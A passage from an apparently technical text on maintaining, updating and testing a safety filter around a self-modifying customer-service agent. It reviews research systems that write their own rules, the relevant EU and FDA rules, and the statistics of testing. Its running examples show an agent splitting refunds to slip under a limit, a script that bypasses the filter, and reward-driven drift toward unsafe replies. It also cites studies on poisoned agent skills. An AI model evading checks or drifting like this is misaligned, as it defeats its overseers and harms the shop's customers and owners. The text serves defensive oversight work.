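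1. Notice the miss. The filter's log doesn't help, because the filter passed all three refunds. The bookkeeper found them in the payment provider's statement.
2. Find the cause. The agent's memory contains the note "refund large orders in parts".
3. Draft a rule. The new version holds any refund that takes a customer's total over 30 days above 200 euros.
4. Check the draft against the other rules and against harmless traffic. The staff replay last month's refunds and find that the draft would have held 14 more, 11 of them legitimate.
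5. Approve it. Somebody other than the person who wrote the draft decides whether 11 extra false alarms a month are acceptable.
6. Release it. For the first few days the rule only records what it would have held.
7. Keep a way back. The staff store the old version so that they can restore it within minutes.

The repair depends on the cause, and often the rule list is not what needs changing:

| Cause of the miss | Example | Repair |
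|---|---|---|
| Unlisted wording | "Your eczema is gone for good" | Add a pattern, or check claims for truth |
| A rule that never covered the harm | Split refunds | Change what the rule tests |
| A route around the filter | A script that contacts the payment provider | Take away the script's key |
| Missing or false information | A log that no longer records reads | Use the database's own log |
| An edit to the filter | A limit raised to 2,000 euros | Restore the limit and withdraw the permission |

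New rules help only with the first two causes. If the staff respond to the last three by adding entries, they make the list longer without closing the gap.

The hardest step in keeping rules up to date is often noticing that they need to change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor finds out when to update a commercial filter, a small language model that classifies conversations as harmful or harmless. Sangfor's security staff collect new attack techniques from customers, their own exercises, research papers and forums. The company learns about new kinds of harmful content mostly through customers, such as a bank whose traffic contained requests for help with gambling that the filter had let through.

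Sangfor also has software that searches for unfamiliar traffic. It turns each conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the average distance to the ten nearest training examples. It keeps conversations whose distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples, and groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, harmless drift or noise. The shop could monitor its agent's replies in the same way, but a rare and serious harm might never produce 30 similar cases.

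Software that looks for unusual inputs can also miss harm in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which starts learning only when an input looks anomalous. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation because they read like normal text. On one of them, its F1 score was 18.8 out of 100, while Sangfor's updated filter scored 99.

In step 6, Sangfor releases a new version if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat is no more than 5 points below the current version's. It trains each version from the same base model on all the data saved so far, so the staff can discard a bad version without it affecting later ones.

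The second condition compares each version only with the one before, so six releases that each lowered the score on an old threat by 5 points could take it from 95 to 65 without failing the test. Sangfor's scores didn't drop like this. Its score on gambling, for example, was 98.6 when it learned that threat and 98.2 two releases later. A fixed minimum score for every threat would prevent such a decline.

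### Updates that should trigger a review

The shop's staff can't wait for misses if the agent changes every day. They can decide in advance which changes call for a look at the rules:

| Change | What to check | When |
|---|---|---|
| New or edited tool | Which services it contacts, and whether each call passes the filter | Before the agent may use it |
| New weights | Saved harmful and harmless cases, and the wording of new replies | Before loading them |
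| New workflow | The order of calls, and whether every step still reaches the filter | Before the switch |
| New memory notes | Notes on refunds, approvals or customer data | Daily, from a selection |
| New product, supplier or payment provider | Words and routes that the rules assume | Before the change |

Changes to tools, weights and workflows can wait for a review because they are relatively rare. Memory is harder to review. If the agent saves 500 notes a day and a person needs half a minute for each, reading them all takes more than four hours. Searching for words such as "refund" would shorten the job, but the search is another word list and will miss some relevant notes.

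The staff should also review the rules when the filter's block count rises or falls, as it did when the agent learned to split refunds and the count fell. Some changes, such as customers slowly adopting new slang, have no specific date, so the staff also need to review the rules regularly.

### Who may loosen a rule

Let L be what the old list blocks and L′ what the new list blocks. An edit then has two effects:

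newly blocked = L′ ∖ L

newly allowed = L ∖ L′

An edit tightens the list if it only blocks more things, and loosens it if it only allows more things. The 30-day limit only tightens rule 2, because any single refund above 200 euros also takes the customer's total above 200. Other edits do both. If the staff replace "guaranteed" and "cure" in rule 1 with "eczema" and "gone", they block one false claim but allow the one the rule used to block. The shop should treat any edit that allows something new as a loosening, whatever its purpose.

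Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, apply this distinction to a system in which a language model drafts the rules for an agent's tool calls. They instruct the model to use evidence from attacks only to remove or restrict permissions. New permissions may come only from trusted examples of legitimate tasks. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text that leads the model to draft a rule permitting the attack.

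The shop could let any member of staff tighten a rule at once, but require two people who don't gain from faster refunds to approve loosening one. The agent could suggest changes in either direction but not put them into effect. Tightening still needs a later review, because too many held refunds annoy customers and cause prompt fatigue in the people who approve them. An emergency rule should therefore expire after a week or two unless somebody confirms it.

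Without separate permissions, a list will probably loosen over time, because staff hear about wrongful blocks far more often than about misses.

### How many gaps are open at once

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate of the burden. If N is the average number of open gaps, λ the rate at which gaps appear, and W the average time for which a gap stays open, then

N = λW

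Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to add 15 new threat scenarios to its filter in about two months, or 0.25 a day. Before it automated the work, a repair took from a few days to a couple of weeks. With a repair time of six days,

N = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5

so on average one or two known kinds of attack would get through at any moment. If gaps appear independently and the staff can repair several at once, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−N), which gives:

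| Time a gap stays open | Average open gaps | Share of time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.17 | 15% |
| 6 days | 1.5 | 78% |
| 36 days | 9 | Almost 100% |

In the last row, a gap goes unnoticed for 30 days before the six-day repair begins. Customers are exposed from the day a gap opens, so faster repairs do little to reduce exposure if discovery takes a month.

The staff also need enough capacity to keep up with new threats. Sangfor's team could handle only three or four scenarios a month by hand, but 7.5 a month were arriving, so the backlog would have grown by about four a month. Ming and colleagues report that each repair took 16 to 24 hours with the automated system, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The system closed 14 of the 15 scenarios. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the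 staff took over.

These figures are a loose guide to the shop's case. The threats came from outsiders who invented attacks or asked for new kinds of harmful content, and the protected models were not changing themselves. The filter was learned, and adding a line to a rule list takes far less than 16 hours of computing. A security company's customers may also attract more attacks than a shop, and the count of 15 includes only threats that somebody found.

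A self-modifying agent adds its own source of gaps. If it makes u updates a day and each has a probability p of opening a gap, then

λ = λ(outside) + u × p

If one update in 20 opens a gap and each repair takes six days, an agent that updates daily adds an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 open gaps. With hourly updates the average rises to 7.2, and the staff would have to finish each repair within six hours to bring it back to 0.3. Releasing each day's updates together would let the staff test them before any customer was affected, though it would not make the updates themselves safer.

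### Rules that software writes

If people are too slow to update the rules, software can write them. Existing designs differ mainly in what has to happen before a new rule takes effect.

Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, describes a system called SISF, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checks every answer before the user receives it. If GPT-4o finds an answer harmful, it blocks it, and a second model writes a rule against similar requests. The rule is either a text pattern or a similarity rule, which blocks requests whose vectors are close to that of the request that led to the harmful answer. Writing the rule takes about two seconds. It then takes effect immediately, without waiting for human approval, though staff can switch it off later.

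Slater sent 520 harmful requests to a model with no safety training. SISF wrote about 240 rules per run, and harmful answers reached the user for only 0.27% of the requests, compared with 84.62% with a static pattern list. Most of this improvement is due to GPT-4o, and Slater acknowledges that the rate would stay low without any rules. The rules mainly save time, because they take 11 to 15 milliseconds and GPT-4o takes about a second.

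In a better test of the rules, Slater let SISF learn from 260 requests, then froze its 159 rules. They blocked 68.5% of another 260 requests. Only 45 of the rules blocked anything. The 68.5% rate is good for a frozen list, although both sets came from the same collection of blunt, single-message requests.

The frozen rules also blocked 2.31% of harmless requests. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, only about 0.3% of the requests blocked by such a list would be harmful. One of the published patterns blocks any request in which "hack" comes shortly before "security", so it would block a customer's question "Can someone hack my security camera?" SISF never removes a rule by itself, so these mistakes accumulate until somebody finds them. Slater also warns that an attacker could provoke the system into writing rules so broad that they block legitimate users, but did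 not test this.

*LiSA* takes the opposite approach and makes new rules wait for evidence. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, start from a language model that allows or refuses actions, and they collect users' reports of its mistakes. Another model turns the reports into general rules in plain language. Each rule has a count of reports that support it, s, and a count of those that contradict it, c. The system treats the rule's true accuracy as unknown and describes it with a standard probability distribution, Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). It uses the rule only if the lowest 5% point of that distribution is at least 0.55. For a rule with no contradictions, this point is

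0.05^(1/(s + 1))

which is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five. A rule therefore needs five uncontradicted reports. If one report contradicts it, it needs about seven in support. For areas where similar cases have different right answers, LiSA also writes narrow rules, which skip this test and serve as hints to the model.

Over simulated deployments of five to ten days, the average F1 score rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When a fifth of the reports were deliberately wrong, it still reached 0.917, but only 0.854 without the evidence test. The test is weaker than it looks because LiSA counts every report from the same day with the same corrected verdict as evidence for a new general rule, whatever the report's subject. On a day with five reported misses and no reported false alarms, a new rule could pass the test immediately. The wrong reports in the experiment were also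 independent of each other, unlike those from customers who all want the same thing.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a set of written safety instructions, memories, procedures and permissions after every task. Less often, it retrains a small guard model on the accumulated cases. Of 1,024 tasks, 14.01% ended unsafely, compared with 24.06% for the best competing system and 28.42% for a version of SafeCoEvo that never changed. The agent also completed 76.08% of tasks, compared with 63.93% for the competitor.

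The system learned from the benchmark's official verdict after each task. A shop has no such verdict and would have to rely on complaints, audits or another model's output. Cheng and colleagues retrain the guard partly because written rules, as they accumulate, start to overlap, conflict and need more upkeep. Moving the knowledge in those rules into the guard's weights reduces this problem, but people can no longer read or edit it line by line.

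EVOLVE, the system in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), writes programs instead of rules. A language model examines what an agent is about to do, names the risk and, if needed, writes a small Python program to check for it. The system merges the program with similar ones from earlier tasks, runs it in isolation, and has a language model audit it before storing it for reuse.

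When the system had to choose from predefined risk categories instead of naming risks itself, its F1 score on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64. Most of the drop came from false alarms, as precision fell from 0.90 to 0.54, much more than recall did. This result is evidence against deciding in advance which kinds of harm exist. It is weaker evidence against fixed rule lists, because only the categories were fixed and the system still wrote new programs for every case.

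Before the audit, more than 20% of the generated programs contained security vulnerabilities on average, and for one model and type of task the figure was 50%. The audit cut the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with another. A language model did both the auditing and the counting, so all these figures could leave out flaws that such models tend to overlook. Reuse makes any remaining flaw more serious because later programs inherit it.

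ActGov has the strictest conditions for releasing rules. A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, searches for any case in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement. If it finds none, administrators review the rules and the system freezes them, so nothing the agent does while working can change them.

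On a benchmark with long, changing tasks, instructions hidden in the agent's data succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts against ActGov. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the four models tested, the agent completed 60.0% of its ordinary tasks under ActGov, compared with 76.7% without protection. When the researchers dropped the human review, shortened the drafting process and used other models to write the rules, the completion rate fell to between 28.3% and 53.3%, while successful attacks remained rare. They changed several things at once, so the lack of human review may explain only part of the drop.

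The most relevant evidence for a changing agent is Zhang and colleagues' test of ActGov's frozen rules on a different benchmark. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks because the rules blocked any action they did not cover. A company would then be under strong pressure to loosen the rules quickly, which is when the separate permissions for loosening matter most.

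### Whether an automatically updated list is still fixed

A filter is fixed if only people can change its rules. Although a model helps draft the rules, the main form of ActGov meets this definition because administrators confirm each version and nothing alters it afterwards. SISF, LiSA, SafeCoEvo and EVOLVE do not meet it because their rules or checks change without a person's decision.

This matters because the agent can influence a filter that learns from its traffic, even if it has no permission to edit the rules. Suppose the shop installs a system like LiSA and lets customers report the filter's mistakes. Customers will report refunds that were held, but not refunds that were too large. After five reports the system may adopt the rule "allow large refunds for returned parcels". Customers' ratings had already trained the agent to favour refunds, and their reports have now shifted the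 filter in the same direction, so the two no longer provide independent protection even though nobody has tampered with either.

Test results also go out of date faster when a filter updates itself. If the staff test the list on Monday and it has 30 new rules by Thursday, Monday's results don't cover the list now in use. Sangfor's approach is a reasonable compromise. Its software does nearly all the work, but its staff confirm each threat before a round begins, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples. The shop could let software draft and test rules at any hour but release them only in numbered versions that a person has approved. Each version would stay fixed while in use, and the log could record which version made each decision.

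The main argument against requiring approval for rule changes is that it is slow. If a harmful pattern spreads within an hour, waiting days for approval may be worse than accepting an imperfect rule. Temporary automatic tightening mostly solves this problem, because it allows nothing new and expires unless someone confirms it. An attacker could still provoke false alarms for a few days.

### What the law asks of systems that keep learning

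Regulators have also had to deal with products that change after approval. Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that answers questions about skin cream and pays refunds is probably not high-risk.

Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The service agent that gave one unreasonable refund, earned a high rating and learned to give more shows how such a loop can start.

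Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. Loosening a harm filter could be a substantial modification if nobody had planned for it and the system's compliance depended on the old rules.

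These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a working procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let it authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends three parts:

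- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they affect one another

The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan can cover both automatic and manual changes.

Both regimes suit an agent whose changes people can describe beforehand, such as monthly retraining on new records with a minimum score for release. They work much less well for an agent that writes its own tools, because nobody can list next month's tools today. A company could instead try to set limits on change, for example that new tools may contact only three named services and must send every payment through the filter. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept limits in place of a list of changes, but the company could check each new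 tool against them.

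## Testing a filter when the system keeps changing

Before the staff release a new rule or a new version of the agent, they want to know how often harm would get past the filter. A test measures this only for the system tested, which may exist for little more than an hour if the agent modifies itself.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the staff give the agent 3,000 tasks with the filter in place, and nothing harmful gets through. If harm gets through in a share p of all tasks and the tests are independent, then n tests in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so a system with that failure rate would have failed at least once in 95% of such runs. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is

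p ≈ 3/n

The 3,000 tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.1%. For a shop with 2,000 tasks a day, that still allows almost two failures a day.

If one test in the 3,000 fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. If the staff then patch the failure, they need new tests to show that the rate is now lower. They can't count the original run as clean, because they could patch any failure they happened to find, however many others existed.

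Smaller runs prove much less. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would still pass. At a true rate of 0.1%, a run of 520 tests, the size of the public prompt set AdvBench, finds no failures 59.4% of the time. A run of 2,100 tests, the size of the largest of the eight public sets compared, finds none 12.2% of the time.

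The bound also assumes that the tests represent real use. As Kaur points out, harm may be concentrated in requests that the test set hardly includes, and then a test run with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. The prompts in two public sets of harmful requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other, but only about 0.06 to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test sets differ from real attacks. The shop could draw its tests from past customers' requests, but those represent future customers less well than past ones.

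This bound covers the agent and filter together. To bound the miss rate of the filter alone at 0.1%, the staff would need to test it on 3,000 harmful outputs and see it block all of them. If the agent produces one harmful output per 1,000 tasks, collecting that many would take about 3 million tasks.

### Why an update can void the result

The 3,000 tests sampled the behaviour of one agent, Aₜ. After an update, the shop has Aₜ₊₁, which has its own failure rate, and the calculation does not connect the two rates. If the agent saves the note "refund large orders in parts" tonight, this morning's failure-free tests put no upper limit on its failure rate tomorrow.

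Tests of the filter alone stay valid as long as nobody changes the filter or the information it uses. Evidence about the agent and filter together needs an additional argument before it can be applied to the modified agent.

One such argument is that the update cannot affect what the tests measured. Developers of safety-critical systems face this problem when they maintain a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, with supporting evidence. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that a change can invalidate either the evidence or the argument, and that its impact, which developers traditionally trace by hand, may not be obvious. In the shop, if only the gateway holds the key to the payment provider, a new memory note cannot open a second route for refunds, so earlier tests for such routes remain valid. No similar argument works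 for tests of rule 1, because almost any update can change the agent's wording.

The other argument is that the new system is no worse than the old. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes statistical methods that can use this assumption. They calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with everything an assessor is prepared to claim.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the approach to self-driving vehicles that move to new operating conditions. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions replace about 120 under the new ones. The benefit levels off, so 3,000 old scenarios would not replace 360. Adverse scenarios in the example are also rarer under the new conditions (9%, compared with 14%), which is a reason to expect no deterioration.

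There is seldom such a reason with a self-modifying agent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual argument that a new version of a model is safe because people used earlier versions safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks. The paper cautions that this reasoning depends on how representative the tests are and cannot guarantee future behaviour. Good performance at work cannot replace safety tests either, since the coding agent described earlier got better at its job while its refusals fell by almost half.

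### The cost of testing every update

If the agent makes 20 updates a day and the staff retest each one in full, they need

20 × 3,000 = 60,000 tests a day

At 30 seconds per test, about 21 copies of the agent would have to run day and night. If a person also needed half a minute to judge each result, the shop would need more than 60 full-time reviewers.

A language model could judge the results, but its errors matter when failures are rare. *MemEvoBench* checked its automatic judge against 50 hand-labelled responses and found it about 96% accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless results would report about 120 failures in a run of 3,000 with no real failures. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would produce only three real failures in a run of that size, and the judge might miss some of them.

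The chance of error also accumulates. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% passes a 3,000-test run 5% of the time. If 100 updates in a row all produced such versions, the staff would almost certainly pass at least one of them. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% over k updates, they can allow each run an error of 5%/k. The number of tests per run is then

n ≈ ln(k / 0.05) / p

| Updates covered | Error allowed per run | Tests per run | Tests in total |
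|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 (five days) | 0.05% | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 7,300 (one year) | 0.0007% | 11,900 | 87 million |

The runs get longer only slowly, and the year's total depends mostly on the number of updates. Releasing each day's 20 updates together would cut that total from 87 million to about 3.2 million, because there would be one-twentieth as many runs and each would be somewhat shorter. If a combined release failed, though, the staff would have to find out which update was responsible.

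### Using the same tests again

The shop's staff won't write 760,000 new tests in five days, so they will probably reuse old ones. Reuse is risky if the results influence which updates the agent proposes next, because the agent may then adapt to the test set instead of becoming safer.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect on performance rather than safety. A language model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest, using the same evaluation set each round. With 2,000 examples in the set, a simple rule that kept the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on separate data. The worst method they compared had a false acceptance rate of 20.7%.

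The method tells the model only whether the system accepted a change, never the scores, and divides the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to each comparison. This works because, once the sequence of past decisions is fixed, the next candidate no longer depends on the test data. The method accepted no false improvements and ended with a gain of 7.02 percentage points, about as good as the best competitor. Dividing the error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, without allowing for the candidates' dependence on the test data, also produced no false acceptances, but with the small evaluation set the gain was only 2.35 points.

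The same counting gives a rough figure for the shop. Suppose the staff keep a secret test set, tell the agent only whether each update passed, and retire the set after the fourth rejection. Over 100 updates, an update and its history of earlier rejections could combine in about 4.1 million ways. Dividing a 5% error among all of them requires about 18,200 tests. Reusing the set lets the staff write far fewer tests than 760,000, but it takes more computing because they run the whole set after every update, 1.82 million runs in all.

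The method fails if test results reach the agent in any other way. An agent that stores memories may remember the tests themselves, so the staff should test a copy of the agent and delete that copy afterwards.

### Regression, paired and rewording tests

Random tasks are useful for estimating a filter's failure rate but slow to reveal rare gaps. Other tests target particular kinds of failure.

A regression suite is a collection of past failures that staff rerun after each change. Saved copies of the agent's harmful replies are useful for testing edits to the rules, but they can't test changes to the agent, because an unchanged rule list will always return the same verdicts on the same replies. After the agent changes, staff need to give it the original tasks again and see what it does now. The suite can show that an old failure has returned, but it can't detect one that nobody has seen.

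Each paired case consists of a harmful example and a similar harmless one, such as "this cream is a guaranteed cure" and "we can't offer a guaranteed cure". A filter that blocked everything would fail the harmless half of the test. *HateCheck* used this contrast to expose detectors that relied too heavily on certain words.

Chen and colleagues propose using a fixed set of paired cases to follow an agent over time. They write the agent's decisions on the whole set after t updates as b(Aₜ) and define "boundary drift" as

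BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ))

where d is a measure of distance that the testers choose in advance. With 200 pairs, d could be the share of the 400 decisions that differ from the original ones. If 12 differ, the drift is 3%. This number measures change, not harm, so the staff have to check whether the 12 decisions got better or worse. Drift on requests unlike any of the pairs goes unnoticed.

Rewording tests change the form of a case but keep its meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. The staff can replace "cures" with "clears", translate a claim into German or put spaces between the letters. They don't need to know the right verdict in advance, because if two versions get different verdicts, at least one is wrong. Actions can be tested the same way. A refund of 540 euros and three refunds of 180 euros for the same parcel have the same effect, and comparing them would have revealed the gap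 in rule 2 before the agent learned to split refunds.

These tests miss errors that affect every version alike, and a careless rewording can change the meaning. They also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If each original case has m versions and the results within such a family have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction that Kaur describes as an approximation gives an effective number of tests of

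n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the staff write 300 claims in ten versions each. If the results for versions of the same claim have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,580 independent tests, and at a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 545. In the second case, if the filter passes every test, the results support a failure rate below 0.55%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would support.

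### Testing combinations

Some failures occur only when several conditions hold at once, and there are usually too many combinations to test them all. IGI Global's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a system with 20 factors that can each take five values. Testing every combination would need about 95 trillion tests, but as few as 45 tests can include every pair of values.

Testers find such a set with a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and every combination of a chosen number of values appears in at least one row. Here is one for three conditions on a refund:

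| Test | Amount | Approval | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 euros | None | Agent's own script |
| 2 | 150 euros | Given | Refund tool |
| 3 | 250 euros | None | Refund tool |
| 4 | 250 euros | Given | Agent's own script |

Any two values from different columns appear together in one of the four rows. But suppose the agent's script bypasses the filter. Testers then need to look for a refund of 250 euros made through the script without approval. This failure occurs only when all three values are combined, and none of the four tests combines them. Covering every combination of three values here takes all eight possible tests.

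The number of values to combine has to be determined empirically. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which most software failures were caused by one or two factors, progressively fewer by three or more, and nearly all by at most six. In several studies, testing all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing did. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports that such studies needed 20 to 700 times fewer tests. The pattern looked similar for databases, web browsers, servers and medical software, according to slides hosted by NASA.

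NIST says the method is not guaranteed to find all defects. Its older summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive".

The results apply well to the filter, which is ordinary software with a few inputs. They apply less well to the agent, because a customer's message can vary in far more ways than a factor with five values, and the agent's behaviour may depend on hundreds of stored notes. The staff could include a few broad factors, such as whether the agent's memory contains notes about refunds, but they would have to think of those factors first.

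### Trying to provoke a known failure

If the staff know which failure they are worried about, they can try to cause it. A tester can spend an afternoon pressing the agent for a quick refund while the person who approves refunds is away, rather than wait for a customer with a large return to do it.

Kaur shows how to weigh a clean result from such an attempt. Let q₁ be the chance that the attempt succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

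(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If, for illustration, an attempt to provoke harm succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed attempt makes the odds that the system is unsafe nine times lower. If ordinary test prompts provoke harm in 0.1% of cases from an unsafe system and 0.05% from an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 harmless results to lower the odds as much. A failed attempt provides no evidence if such attempts succeed equally often against both kinds of system.

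To estimate q₁, the staff need a system they know is unsafe. They can make one by adding the note "refund large orders in parts" to a copy of the agent. If the tester can't get this copy to split a refund, a clean result for the real agent is little evidence that the agent is safe. All the messages the tester sends during the afternoon count as one attempt, because each depends on the answers before it.

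### Tests that follow an agent over time

All these methods examine one version of the agent. A longer test lets the agent learn and measures how its behaviour changes. *MemEvoBench* does this with 108 question cases on subjects such as health, finance and customer service, and 83 cases in which the agent uses tools. Each case has three rounds of related but different requests. The agent starts with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries, and every answer it gives goes into that memory before the next round. In one version of the test, a simulated customer also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

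The table shows the share of unsafe answers in the question cases for three of the nine models:

| Model | Customer feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 49% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | Biased | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 67% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biased | 66% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 69% | 69% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Biased | 69% | 75% | 77% |

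A test that stopped after round 1 would have found almost no difference between the two kinds of feedback. By round 3, biased feedback had added 14 to 25 percentage points for these models. Giving the agent tools to look up facts and correct its own memory helped a great deal, but even with them, GPT-5's rate under biased feedback rose from 16% in round 1 to 46% in round 3.

The increase from one round to the next is harder to interpret because the later requests may be more difficult. Even without any memory, the smallest model, Qwen3-32B, was unsafe in 78.3% of the tool cases in round 1 and 89.2% in round 3. Comparing kinds of feedback within the same round avoids this problem. The shop could also avoid it by repeating the same tests after every period of learning, on copies of the system that can't remember them.

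The rates are also much higher than a shop should expect, because the researchers filled the memories with misleading entries and made the feedback one-sided. They did not test an outside filter, and three rounds is a short test for an agent that updates 20 times a day.

Few studies test whether a repair lasts. Chen and colleagues conclude in their October 2026 survey that evidence remains sparse on repairing everything that an unsafe memory or skill has influenced, and on how agents behave when they resume learning after a repair. They graded 12 groups of benchmarks and defence studies by which stages of a failure each group tested. None fully tested rollback, verified deletion or a user's ability to challenge what the agent had stored. Chen and colleagues selected these studies, so the grades don't measure how common such tests are across the field.

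Reported results suggest that deleting the original cause is often not enough. In the SkillJack study, 80% of attacks that worked through an agent's skills still worked after researchers deleted the record from which the agent had derived the skill. In another study, EVOMAL, agents copied harmful patterns from eight planted skills into 31 to 64 new ones. Repairs can also remove useful knowledge. The SafeEvolve defence reduced harm carried into new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but success on ordinary tasks in those sessions fell from 53.3% to 40.7%.

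Chen and colleagues therefore propose that testers let the agent resume learning for a stated number of updates after a repair, then repeat the same tests. In the shop, the staff would delete the note about splitting refunds, let a copy of the agent learn from another 100 simulated customers, and test its refunds again. The habit could return because the agent had copied it into a script, or because customers still reward it.

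### Failures between tests

Periodic tests work best against gradual decline, when each result gives some warning about the next. They give little protection against sudden failures, like that of the service agent whose safety collapsed at round 60. If the shop tests its agent once a week, a sudden failure lasts three and a half days on average before the next test. A small test may then miss it, since an agent that fails on 20% of requests has about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row.

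Live sampling helps to cover the time between tests. Each day, the staff read a random selection of the replies that the filter passed. These replies come from the current agent and real customers, so the staff don't have to guess what representative tests would look like. Suppose the agent sends 2,000 replies a day and the staff read 100:

| Harmful share of passed replies | Chance of finding one in a day | Average time to find one | Harmful replies sent by then |
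|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1 day | About 100 |
| 1% | 63% | 1.6 days | About 32 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10.5 days | About 21 |

Even if staff recognise every harmful reply they read, as the calculation assumes, they read only one reply in 20, so about 20 harmful replies go out for each one they find. Sampling limits how long a failure lasts but can't prevent the first harm, so it is a poor defence when a single failure would be a disaster.

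For some harms, staff can check every case instead of a sample. A program can total each customer's refunds from the payment provider's statement every night, which would reveal split refunds within a day, whatever method the agent used. No such record exists for false medical claims, so somebody has to read the replies.

The staff can also limit how many customers a new version reaches. If a new version handles 5% of conversations on its first day, it sends about 100 replies, and the staff can read them all. But an agent that updates 20 times a day replaces each version after 72 minutes. By then, that version has sent about five replies. To get a full day's evidence on one version, the staff would have to hold back the other updates until the next day.

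## What can be proved about a filter, and what cannot

A test result describes one version of the agent and may no longer be valid after the next update. A proof about the filter can also cover future versions, because it need not assume anything about how the agent works. Rule 3, which holds outgoing data after the agent has read a customer record, is simple enough for a complete proof that the filter enforces it.

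### A proof that leaves out the agent

The filter sorts every action into one of four kinds: a read of a customer record, a send to somewhere outside the company, an approval by a person, or anything else. Rule 3 then becomes an automaton with two states, which starts in Open:

| State | Read | Send | Approval | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Go to Held | Allow, stay in Open | Stay in Open | Stay in Open |
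| Held | Stay in Held | Block | Go to Open | Stay in Held |

Call a read "pending" until an approval follows it. A trace breaks rule 3 if it contains a send while a read is pending. The claim is that no trace the filter permits ever does this, however long it is. The proof is by induction on two statements:

- (a) The automaton is in Held exactly when some read is pending.
- (b) No send so far happened while a read was pending.

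Before the agent has done anything, there are no reads or sends and the automaton is in Open, so both statements are true. Now suppose they are true after n actions, and take each kind of action that could come next:

1. A read is pending as soon as it happens, and the table puts the automaton in Held, so (a) stays true. Statement (b) concerns only sends.
2. After an approval no read is pending, and the automaton is in Open.
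3. The filter permits a send only in Open. By (a), no read is pending at that point, so the send does not break the rule and (b) stays true. The state and the pending reads do not change.
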